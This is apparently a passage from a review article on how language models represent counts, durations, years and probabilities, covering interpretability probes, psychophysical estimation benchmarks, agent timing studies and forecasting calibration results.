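| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe R² | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
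| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all Gemma-3 sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The curve and the overlapping features appeared in other models too, but the count was less precise than in Claude. With counts spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.79 means a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with about 5 for an R² of 0.985. The linear probe is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since Gemma-3-4B has a probe R² of only 0.49 but belongs to a family that breaks lines well. Pythia-410M did far better than the largest GPT-2 model despite having fewer parameters, and T-Tech suspects that the formatting of the training text explains the difference.

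Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, tried to improve the curve in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They first confirmed that removing the curve's three main directions in Llama-3.1-8B made line breaks much less accurate. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the hidden states towards a perfect, evenly spaced helix, without rewarding the model for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

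Most of the benefit must have come from changes elsewhere in the hidden states, rather than from tidying the curve. Ordinary training improved the model more than training on the helix did, but barely tidied the curve, whose fit to the helix rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the helix itself. And when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. They didn't try a logarithmic helix as a target, which would have shown whether the even spacing mattered.

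The same mechanism seems to handle other kinds of length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words. The model almost always hit the target exactly up to ten words, and at 24 words its median error was below four. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence was left and matched the current position to the target length using aligned curves, as in Claude.

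These heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and let it continue a third. When they replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model ended the third string at about the shorter length. They also searched ordinary text and found the heads active near the ends of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show how varied the heads' uses are but not how common those uses are.

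Results for other counts are more mixed. Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B. For the column of a table and the depth of nested brackets, a single axis captured over 90% of the variation between average states. Indentation in computer code needed two or three axes, and table rows needed up to four. The bracket axis may mostly separate text inside brackets from text outside them, because in Gemma-2-2B the states for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical in direction and only depth 0 stands apart. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean scales appear when the model can work out the value from the current token alone. Claude's character count is an exception, because it depends on every token since the last line break.

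How the curve develops during training also supports the claim that models use it. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model to break lines at one fixed width. The curve formed fairly suddenly, just as the model began to break lines correctly. Removing the count directions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

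### Estimates pulled towards the middle

Most of this evidence comes from inside the network, but BayesBench, a set of estimation tasks by Ma and colleagues, uses the older psychophysical approach of inferring an observer's method from its answers. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, estimated marker positions, line ratios, maze distances and conversation durations. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both. Each prompt included earlier trials, so a model could learn which values were typical.

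An observer who knows the typical values should use them to correct a noisy measurement. Under the standard Bayesian formula,

estimate = w · prior mean + (1 − w) · measurement,

w = prior precision / (prior precision + measurement precision),

where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose markers usually lie around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the observer's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1. The precisions are 25 and 100, so w is 0.2. A marker at 0.6 is then judged to be at 0.56 on average, and one at 0.2 at 0.24. This is central tendency. If blur doubles the measurement noise, w rises to 0.5 and the estimates move to 0.5 and 0.3.

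Because cruder strategies also produce central tendency, Ma and colleagues scored whether w changed in the right direction when they changed the conditions. They made five changes in each of three tasks: telling the model that the data were noisy, giving it the range of recent values, blurring all the images equally, blurring them more and more, and supplying a longer history. Each change scores +1 if w rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. If the model almost ignores the stimulus, the change scores 0. The total score ranges from −15 to 15.

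The results for each task add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick, 6.8 for GPT-4o, 6.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lowest total. The scoring is generous because a model that doesn't change at all gets the full score. The message about noisy data also included the instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so part of the score measures whether the model follows instructions. The blur conditions are the fairest test because the prompt doesn't include an instruction to rely less on the image. In the line-ratio task, many models gave the image less weight as it became noisier.

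GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency score but combined text and images poorly. Its error in the maze task was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. The text should then get 400 times the weight of the image, which leaves the image about 0.25%. When GPT-5 Mini received both, the image influenced its answers more than it should have. However, GPT-5 Mini may have achieved its near-perfect text result by calculating the distance rather than estimating it. The text described the path in detail, and GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose reasoning Ma and colleagues could not switch off.

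Ma and colleagues do not report whether their observers with a logarithmic step fitted better than the others. The difference would be hard to detect over such narrow ranges. In the blurred example above, the ordinary observer gives average estimates of 0.30 and 0.50 for markers at 0.2 and 0.6. A logarithmic observer with the same w and a prior centred on 0.4 would give about 0.28 and 0.49. Line lengths spanning a factor of 100 or more would separate the two observers much more clearly.

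## Do models compress time?

Language models deal with time in three forms, and a network could compress any one of them without compressing the others. Calendar dates such as 1874, which mark points in time, and stated durations such as "five minutes" both reach the model as text. The time that passes while an agent works is different, because a network has no built-in clock and must infer elapsed time from other cues.

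### Years measured from the present

A logarithmic scale for years needs a starting point. Counting from the year 1 would compress recent centuries very little, since 1525 and 2524 differ by a factor of only 1.7. The present is a more natural choice. Counting back from the present puts last year and the year before far apart, while 1525 and 1526 are almost at the same point.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for this scale in 12 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, about a million pairs. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from a "reference-log" distance. For two years i and j and a reference year R, it is

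- on the same side of R: d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||
- on opposite sides of R: d = |log|R − i| + log|R − j||

With R set to 2025 and natural logarithms, 2015 and 1925 are 2.3 apart, because 1925 is ten times as far from 2025 as 2015 is. The years 1925 and 1525 are only 1.6 apart. The formula gives odd results near the reference year, where 2024 and 2026 have a distance of zero and 2025 has no defined distance from any year.

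The table shows the R² of each distance when fitted to six models' ratings. The last column gives a separate estimate of the reference year, based on where the model rated neighbouring years least similar.

| Model | Ordinary log | Edit distance | Reference-log, R = 2025 | Estimated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2010 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2012 |
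| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | unclear |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 2024 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2011 |

The ratings only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point near the present and follow the "Weber-Fechner law" around it. The reference-log distance fitted best in six of the 12 models, but in one of those six it explained less than 4% of the variation. The fit also does not simply improve with size, since it was worse in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 14-billion one.

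The best evidence comes from a control in which the prompt called the same four-digit figures numbers instead of years. With this prompt, the ordinary logarithm predicted Llama-3.1-70B's ratings much better than the reference-log distance did (0.71 against 0.49), so the word "year" clearly changed how the model rated the figures. For GPT-4o, however, the reference-log distance was also the best predictor for plain numbers, and it fitted them better (0.65) than it fitted years.

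The researchers set the reference year R to 2025 rather than estimating it from the ratings, because a fitted value might absorb other influences, such as spelling. They therefore never showed that 2025 predicts the ratings better than 2010 or 1950 would. The choice matters because the formula is steep near the reference. With R at 2025, the formula places 2010 as far from 2024 as from 1800. That is an odd description of Llama-3.1-70B, which separated neighbouring years best around 2010.

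Li and colleagues also searched the ten open models for units that respond more strongly to "Year: 1-8-7-4" than to "Number: 1-8-7-4". In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective units was lowest at a particular year and rose in both directions from it. The researchers fitted the activity in each layer to the logarithm of the distance from 2025. The best fit they highlight, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, had an R² of 0.756. This can't establish a logarithmic code, because a logarithm would fit even a perfectly straight rise in activity from 2024 back to 1525 with an R² of 0.77. Li and colleagues do not report a straight-line fit to the same units, which would have been the obvious comparison.

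### How much people write about each year

The pattern could also come from the amount of text about each year, in which case the network would not need to represent the present. Efficient coding predicts the finest resolution around the years that people mention most. If mentions of a year were inversely proportional to its distance from some peak year, the predicted scale would be logarithmic on both sides of the peak.

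van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, provide numbers that help to separate the two explanations. They counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the training text of the OLMo2 models. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the text ran to 2023. They also measured which year a model treats as the present from its grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and the first year at which present or future forms become more likely marks the boundary. Across 13 base models, this boundary was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

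The grammatical boundary for Llama-3.1-8B was 2022, but the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family has an estimated reference year of 2010, which looks much more like a peak in the amount of text than like the present. The same is true of the estimates for Gemini and Qwen2.5-14B, but not of GPT-4o's, which is 2024. The comparison is loose because the year counts come from OLMo2's training text and the similarity ratings come from other models. Running the similarity task on OLMo2 would fix this, and it could separate the two explanations because the amount of text in OLMo2's training data peaks more than a decade before the model's grammatical present.

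Li and colleagues acknowledge that the training text plays a role in this pattern. They took vectors for the same years from three text-embedding models. The reference-log distance explained 52% to 64% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, about as much as in the best chat models. The researchers treat these vectors as reflecting the training text. But embedding models are also trained networks. The result therefore shows that the pattern doesn't depend on a chat model answering questions, but we can't tell from it how much of the pattern is in the text.

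Another account of how models represent years uses no reference point. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) look at how often two years appear near each other, adjusting for how common each year is. They find that this depends mainly on the interval between the years and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. From that pattern alone they derive a smooth, rippled curve that closely matches the layout of years in simple word embeddings and inside a language model.

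If only the interval matters, 1900 and 1910 should be as far apart as 2000 and 2010, but on a reference-log scale centred on 2025, the later pair is six times as far apart. Karkada and colleagues' theory also counts against the simple text-frequency explanation, because it removes the effect of frequency. Hidden states may space years fairly evenly, with compression appearing only when a model has to rate similarity.

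Linear probes can't settle whether models compress time. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports directions, and even single neurons, that track when people lived and events happened. But Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can also recover the year from their curve, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more of the ripples.

### Stories in which time drags

The main evidence that models compress stated durations is the spacing Cacioli found between hidden states, since the ranges in BayesBench are too narrow to reveal logarithmic compression. A newer benchmark covers felt duration instead.

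*The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) presents two short stories about events that lasted equally long and asks the reader which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends the evening either polishing silver and ironing tablecloths or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. Most people say the evening with the fan felt longer to Emily. The benchmark has 6,684 such pairs, built from 115 templates, and covers five illusions from psychology. Time is supposed to stretch when an event is emotional, unexpected, unfamiliar or out of order, and when an interval is filled with activity or, over longer periods, empty. Each question asks about either the character's experience or the reader's own.

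Sixty people each answered 25 questions from a hand-edited set of 250. They showed the predicted preference in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and perspective. The 14 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the same story as people every time, but chose the predicted story more often, by an average of 17 percentage points. For filled and empty intervals from the character's perspective, people chose the predicted story 70% of the time and models 84%.

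Bao and Srikumar had the stories rewritten without words that named or judged the manipulation, and most of the effects remained, so the models were not just reacting to those words. One exception was the preference for the empty evening, which fell towards chance.

The models don't need a sense of time to give these answers. They read a description of an evening, which takes them far less than an evening to process, and need only know that time seems to pass slowly when people are bored. The exaggeration is consistent with this explanation, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% on a question that divides people 70 to 30. Knowledge of the psychology literature could also contribute. Qwen3-32B referred to research or a named theory in 39% of its reasoning traces, but it chose the predicted story no more often in those traces than in the rest.

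People in this study were also judging descriptions, so their answers may reflect beliefs about time as much as felt time. Because both events in a pair last equally long, the benchmark can't show whether a model compresses long durations relative to short ones. Testing that would require stories whose events differ in duration by known ratios.

### Agents that keep time

Interval timing is closer to the original psychophysics because the duration passes while the agent performs the task. It is also the best-known case of scalar variability in people and animals.

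In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error on a task borrowed from experiments with monkeys. A red flash is followed 167 to 1,667 milliseconds later by a yellow one, and the agent must then wait equally long before looking at a target. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, were almost perfect, even on intervals they had not been trained on. Their internal activity rose until the yellow flash and then fell, returning to its starting level after the same amount of time. The network therefore worked as an ordinary counter, and the agents' errors were so small that they showed no sign of Weber's law.

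An agent without memory also learned the task, though less accurately, by moving its gaze along a fixed path and using its gaze position on the screen as a clock. Its errors look more human, because its estimates showed central tendency and their spread grew with the interval, with an exponent of 0.7. Scalar variability would give an exponent of 1, and small independent errors at each step would give 0.5. The agent with the poorer clock produced the more human-like pattern, which suggests that the pattern reflects a limitation rather than an efficient design.

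In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) tested scalar variability more formally. Their agents put an onion in an oven and had to collect the soup after a hidden cooking time of 4 to 24 steps. The researchers measured when each agent began to check the oven continuously. Scalar timing requires the average start of checking to match the cooking time, the standard deviation to grow in proportion to that average, and the ratio of the two to stay constant. No network met all three conditions.

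That verdict is a little harsh as a test of Weber's law, which concerns variability, not accuracy. In two of the recurrent networks, the standard deviation rose with the average, and the ratio of the two showed no significant trend. These networks failed only because they checked at the wrong time. But with just six cooking times, the lack of a significant trend is weak evidence that the ratio is constant.

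Another task in the same kitchen tests whether the agent's scale for time is linear or logarithmic. The agent learns to deliver soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one, and is then tested on times in between. The bisection point is the duration at which it chooses each counter half the time. For training times of 2 and 32 steps, a linear scale would put the bisection point at 17, the arithmetic mean, and a logarithmic scale would put it at 8, the geometric mean. The recurrent agents' bisection points stayed within about 1.2 times the geometric mean, which would be below 10 for these training times. In the 148 human experiments that Pednekar and colleagues use for comparison, people's bisection points were closer to the arithmetic mean.

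On this measure the agents compress time more than people do. But a linear scale with noise that grows over time would also lower the bisection point, and training never rewarded any particular answer for intermediate times. The agents' discrimination also followed Weber's law only in some cases. When the long time was three times the short one, one type of network became relatively less precise as both times grew.

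### Judging one's own working time

Language models have less information about time than these agents, because they receive tokens rather than input at regular intervals. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models use the amount of text as a stand-in for time. Six models were given pairs of chatbot replies and chose which took longer to generate, with 67% to 92% accuracy. The prompt stated that both replies were generated at the same constant speed, so the models only had to identify the longer text.

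Models do much worse when they have to judge their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to predict how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median prediction was 6.1 times too long. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) repeated the exercise with newer agents on 222 tasks, many taking minutes or hours. They also told the agents how long to work. The forecast exponent below is the slope of forecasts against real runtimes on logarithmic axes, so 1 means no compression. The typical errors are factors, so 2 means twice or half the true time.

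| Agent | Forecast exponent | Typical forecast error | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer | Typical error in recall, time cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 1.9 times | about 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.89 | 3.8 | 5.0 times | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.12 | 2.9 | 12.1 times | about 2.6 |

The forecasts are inaccurate but hardly compressed. Even the exponents of 0.89 may be slightly too low, because chance variation in the measured runtimes flattens the slope.

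Fable works too long when asked to work for a short time and stops early when asked to work for a long one, as people do when they reproduce durations. Its runtime grows as the requested time to the power 0.24. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think Fable mostly works until the task is done, whatever time was requested, which would be a simpler explanation than compression. On open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, the exponent rose to 0.77.

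The recall test shows that the agents had been reading elapsed time from their logs. With the full record of a session available, Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the truth. Without timestamps and other explicit time cues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, mainly because of short question-answering tasks.

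## On what scale do models hold probabilities?

A model could plausibly hold probabilities on a linear, logarithmic or log-odds scale. Log-odds is an option for probability, but not for number or duration, because probability is bounded at both 0 and 1. The step from 1% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 51% on a linear scale, and as long as the step from 50% to 100% on a logarithmic one. The log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), spreads out values near both 0 and 1, so 1% and 2% are 0.70 apart, as are 98% and 99%, while 50% and 51% are only 0.04 apart.

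### Softmax

Language models use something close to the log-odds scale whenever they predict a token, because their designers built it in. At the last layer, the model multiplies its rescaled hidden state h by a list of weights u for each token, which gives each token a score, z = u · h. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

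ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

The difference between a model's scores for two answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the log-odds of "yes". Adding 2.3 to this difference multiplies the odds by 10, which moves "yes" from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 9%, or from 50% to 91%.

This holds for any weights, even random ones, so it is not evidence of what a network has learned. It is also a reason to expect to find the logarithm of a text's probability in late hidden states. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* describes how researchers apply the same formula to earlier layers to see which words those layers would predict. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that ridge regression on hidden states recovers a string's length-adjusted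 log-probability moderately well.

### The probability of a word and the probability of rain

Suppose a model continues "The chance of rain tomorrow is" with "30%", and gives the token "30" a probability of 0.2. The 0.2 is the probability that "30" is the next token, while the 30% is the stated chance of rain. The hidden states may also contain an estimate of the chance of rain that differs from the number the model writes. Softmax puts the 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, but the network need not represent the chance of rain that way.

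Researchers can make the two kinds of probability coincide. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to revise forecasts and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the new forecast. The log-odds of the forecast is therefore the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". This need not hold when a model writes its forecast as a number.

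### Linear in log-odds

In 2012 the psychologists Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney argued that human distortions of probability and frequency follow a common pattern. If p is the true probability and π is the one a person reports or acts on, then

ln(π/(1 − π)) = γ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − γ) · ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

where γ is the slope and p₀ is the fixed point, the probability that people get right on average. A slope below 1 pulls every other probability towards the fixed point. With a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50%, a true 1% has log-odds of −4.60. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −2.76, which is a probability of 6%.

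| True probability | Log-odds | Log-odds × 0.6 | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −4.14 | 1.6% |
| 1% | −4.60 | −2.76 | 6.0% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.32 | 21% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.32 | 79% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.76 | 94% |

In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a series of displays and reported a relative frequency from the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, as a slope below 1 predicts, though a few did the opposite.

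Central tendency could also produce a slope of 0.6, even if the internal scale isn't distorted. Suppose an observer represents log-odds accurately on average, but with noise, and knows that most log-odds lie around 0. By Bayes' rule, the observer should shrink each measurement towards 0, and the slope is 0.6 if the variance of the noise is two-thirds that of the prior.

### Stretching the forecasts

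Most evidence on models comes from calibration studies, which compare forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. If the forecasts are too close to 50%, multiplying their log-odds by a number above 1, called the recalibration slope, should improve them.

A recalibration slope of 1.67 implies a slope of 0.6 of the kind measured in the human studies only if there is no noise. Calibration measures how often events happen at a given forecast, whereas the human studies measure what people report at a given true probability. The Bayesian observer above reports about 6% on average when the truth is 1%, but it is close to calibrated because some of the events it forecasts at 6% are much more likely than that. A model could likewise be well calibrated and still have a slope of 0.6 by the human studies' measure.

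*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of OpenAI's o3 search the news and make separate forecasts, which a supervisor model reconciles. The system then multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 10% into 2.2%. In a comparison of corrections on questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, this multiplication lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The best fitted slope, or multiplier, was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

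Alur and colleagues conclude that language models hedge too much, but the slope of 2.27 comes from combined forecasts, and combining forecasts can itself make them too cautious. Suppose two analysts start from 50%, study independent evidence, and each correctly arrive at 70%. Their combined evidence justifies 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%, and correcting that average to 84% takes a slope of 2. Copies of o3 that search the same news share much of their evidence, so the effect should be weaker for them, but it could still account for part of the slope. The superforecasters' slope has the same problem, since it comes from the median of many people's forecasts.

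Some of the hedging is also deliberate. When o3 estimated whether César Cielo would still hold a swimming world record a month later, it calculated that the record had a 0.13% chance of being broken in any week, or about 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for major meets and a possible Wikipedia update, and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknowns. o3 made this adjustment in words, and a model with a perfectly linear internal scale could do the same.

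Newer systems do not consistently need stretching. Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to questions published between May and July 2026, and it made the forecasts slightly worse. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) fitted both a slope and a shift to the log-odds. For Kimi, the table uses Murphy's preferred measure, the Brier index, which runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

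| Study | Model | Correction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | o3 | Fixed slope of 1.73 | Brier score 5.6% better |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Fixed slope of 1.73 | Brier score 1.7% worse |
| Murphy | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Fitted slope and shift | No clear gain |
| Murphy | Kimi K2.5 | Fitted slope and shift | Brier index 0.7 to 1.5 points better |

The smaller gain for Kimi came when the prompt included the market's own forecast. Murphy also found that the direction of the error depends on the source of the question. Forecasts were overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the database DBnomics, which involve seasonal data such as temperatures. A single internal scale with a slope below 1 would make a model underconfident on both.

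Models can also be overconfident when forecasting real events. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), Qwen-32B was almost certain of events that happened only half the time, and GPT-4.1 was well calibrated only for forecasts below about 70%. When the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time. Changing the prompt shouldn't affect calibration this much if the errors came mainly from a fixed internal scale.

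Like language models, people can make cautious forecasts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports an average recalibration slope of 1.45 for political questions and 1.06 for sports on Polymarket, where people bet money.

The range below 5%, where the candidate scales differ most, is the least explored. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* describes forecasts below 10% as fairly well calibrated, but that range is too broad to distinguish 1% from 6%. Among 100 events that a model puts at 6%, about six should happen if the model is right and about one if the true rate is 1%, so even 100 events are barely enough to tell the two apart. Murphy's system also doesn't submit forecasts below 2%. Forecasting 6% when the true rate is 1% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average, so the score is a poor way to detect such errors. Most of the improvement in Alur and colleagues' forecasts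 came from those between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so their slope is little evidence about rare events.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Another test is whether a model's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 100%. If the model compresses probabilities toward 50% with a slope of 0.6, a true 10% becomes 21% and a true 90% becomes 79%, which still add up to 100%. But with more than two possible outcomes, the total is too high. Five equally likely outcomes would each get about 30% instead of 20%, for a total of 152%.

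Models' probabilities for an event and its complement also fail to total 100%. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b-instruct for intuitive estimates of 1,728 dice events and their complements. The totals were off by 13 percentage points on average. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's forecasts had a squared error of 0.047 for complements, or a typical miss of 22 points, and 0.224 for sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, or about 47 points. Something other than symmetric compression, such as noise or sensitivity to wording, must cause the errors on complements.

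Compression could still contribute to the larger errors on sets of outcomes, but if it were the main cause, stretching the log-odds should have made GPT-5.1's forecasts more coherent. Instead, the combined violations for complements and larger sets grew by 28%. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model, which reads the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revises them together, did far better. It reduced different kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When it could not see the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Much of GPT-5.1's error therefore seems to come from how it judged the evidence on each question, which changing the scale would not fix.

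### How likely is "unlikely"?

Models often express probabilities in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

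Models gave higher numbers than people did for both "unlikely" and "likely". If they had only compressed probabilities towards 50% more than people do, their numbers would have been higher for "unlikely" but lower for "likely". The average values of the two words add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. In the log-odds equation, this looks more like a shift of the whole line than a change of slope. The shift was about two points larger for negative words, which would fit some extra compression, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference suggestive at best.

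Probability words also convey little about rare events. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies of people and puts "unlikely" at 19.8% and "very unlikely" at 11.6%. In Petridis and colleagues' list, only "impossible" clearly belongs below 5%.

Converting numerical probabilities into words is harder for some models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored models on how well they put likelihoods into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, while the other models were generally miscalibrated. A model can evidently have trouble with the words for probability whatever its internal scale.

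### Weights inferred from gambles

Economists and psychologists often infer the scale from choices, using Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. In this theory, people multiply the subjective value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. A common form of the weight is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c).

Without the outer exponent, this would be the linear-in-log-odds function with slope c and a fixed point of 50%. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), a c between 0 and 1 gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With c at 0.6, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.8%, almost the same as in the log-odds example.

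That study estimates c from certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a model considers as good as a gamble. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a weighting curve to both reasoning and conversational models. But it is hard to separate how a model weighs probability from how it values money. Suppose a model prices a 1% chance of $1,000 at $10. It may weigh the 1% correctly and value money linearly, or it may weigh the 1% as 5.8% and value an amount x as x^0.62, which gives almost the same price. Changing the prize doesn't help, because the price would be about 1% of the prize in both cases. Telling them apart takes gambles that each have several possible prizes, or assumptions about the shape of the curves. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that models' decisions are unstable under uncertainty about what they know, so a curve fitted to one set of prompts may not fit another.

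Recent models mostly follow expected value, the average payoff of a gamble. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, chose the gamble in 94% to 99.9% of trials where its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and in at most 10% of trials where it was lower. Versions of prospect theory still fitted best for eight of the nine models tested, partly because the models preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal. A curved value function for money would explain that preference without distortion of probability. The choices would be evidence against a compressed probability scale only if the gambles included small chances, because a scale with its fixed point at 50% leaves an even chance unchanged.

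### Beliefs inside the network

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for probabilities in the language models' hidden states. They gave six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families sequences of 20,000 letters from artificial processes called hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a letter at each move. An ideal observer can use the letters so far to work out the probability that the process is in each state.

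Linear probes recovered these probabilities with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across the 40 processes and six models. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the hidden state than a linear readout of the correct next-letter probabilities or their logarithms could. The models therefore seem to represent the beliefs as well as the prediction. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief in a middle layer, matching log-probabilities usually appeared in later layers, though not in the Gemma models. The models' predictions also moved towards the new belief. This suggests that a network can represent a belief first and later convert it into logarithms for the output.

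Both scales have advantages for a network. Prediction requires averaging, which is simplest with plain probabilities. For example, if a process has a 70% chance of being in a state that emits F 90% of the time, and a 30% chance of being in one that emits F 10% of the time, the chance of F is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Learning from evidence is simplest with log-odds, because each new observation adds a fixed amount to them.

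Probes for plain probabilities succeed, but the model could still hold its beliefs as log-odds. If probabilities are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in their log-odds, and between 1% and 99% it still accounts for 95%. Only a test with many probabilities near 0% or 100% would distinguish the two scales. The beliefs tested were about the source of a string of letters, and a model might represent the chance of an election result or a flood differently.

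Zhu, Yan and Griffiths asked Gemma about dice rolls, which are closer to real events. They compressed the model's last hidden state for each question into ten variables and trained one of them to change sign when the question changed to its complement. They treated that variable as log-odds and converted it into a probability. On 480 new questions, the recovered probabilities of an event and its complement added up to within 4 percentage points of 100% on average, compared with 14 for the model's written answers. The recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written answers.

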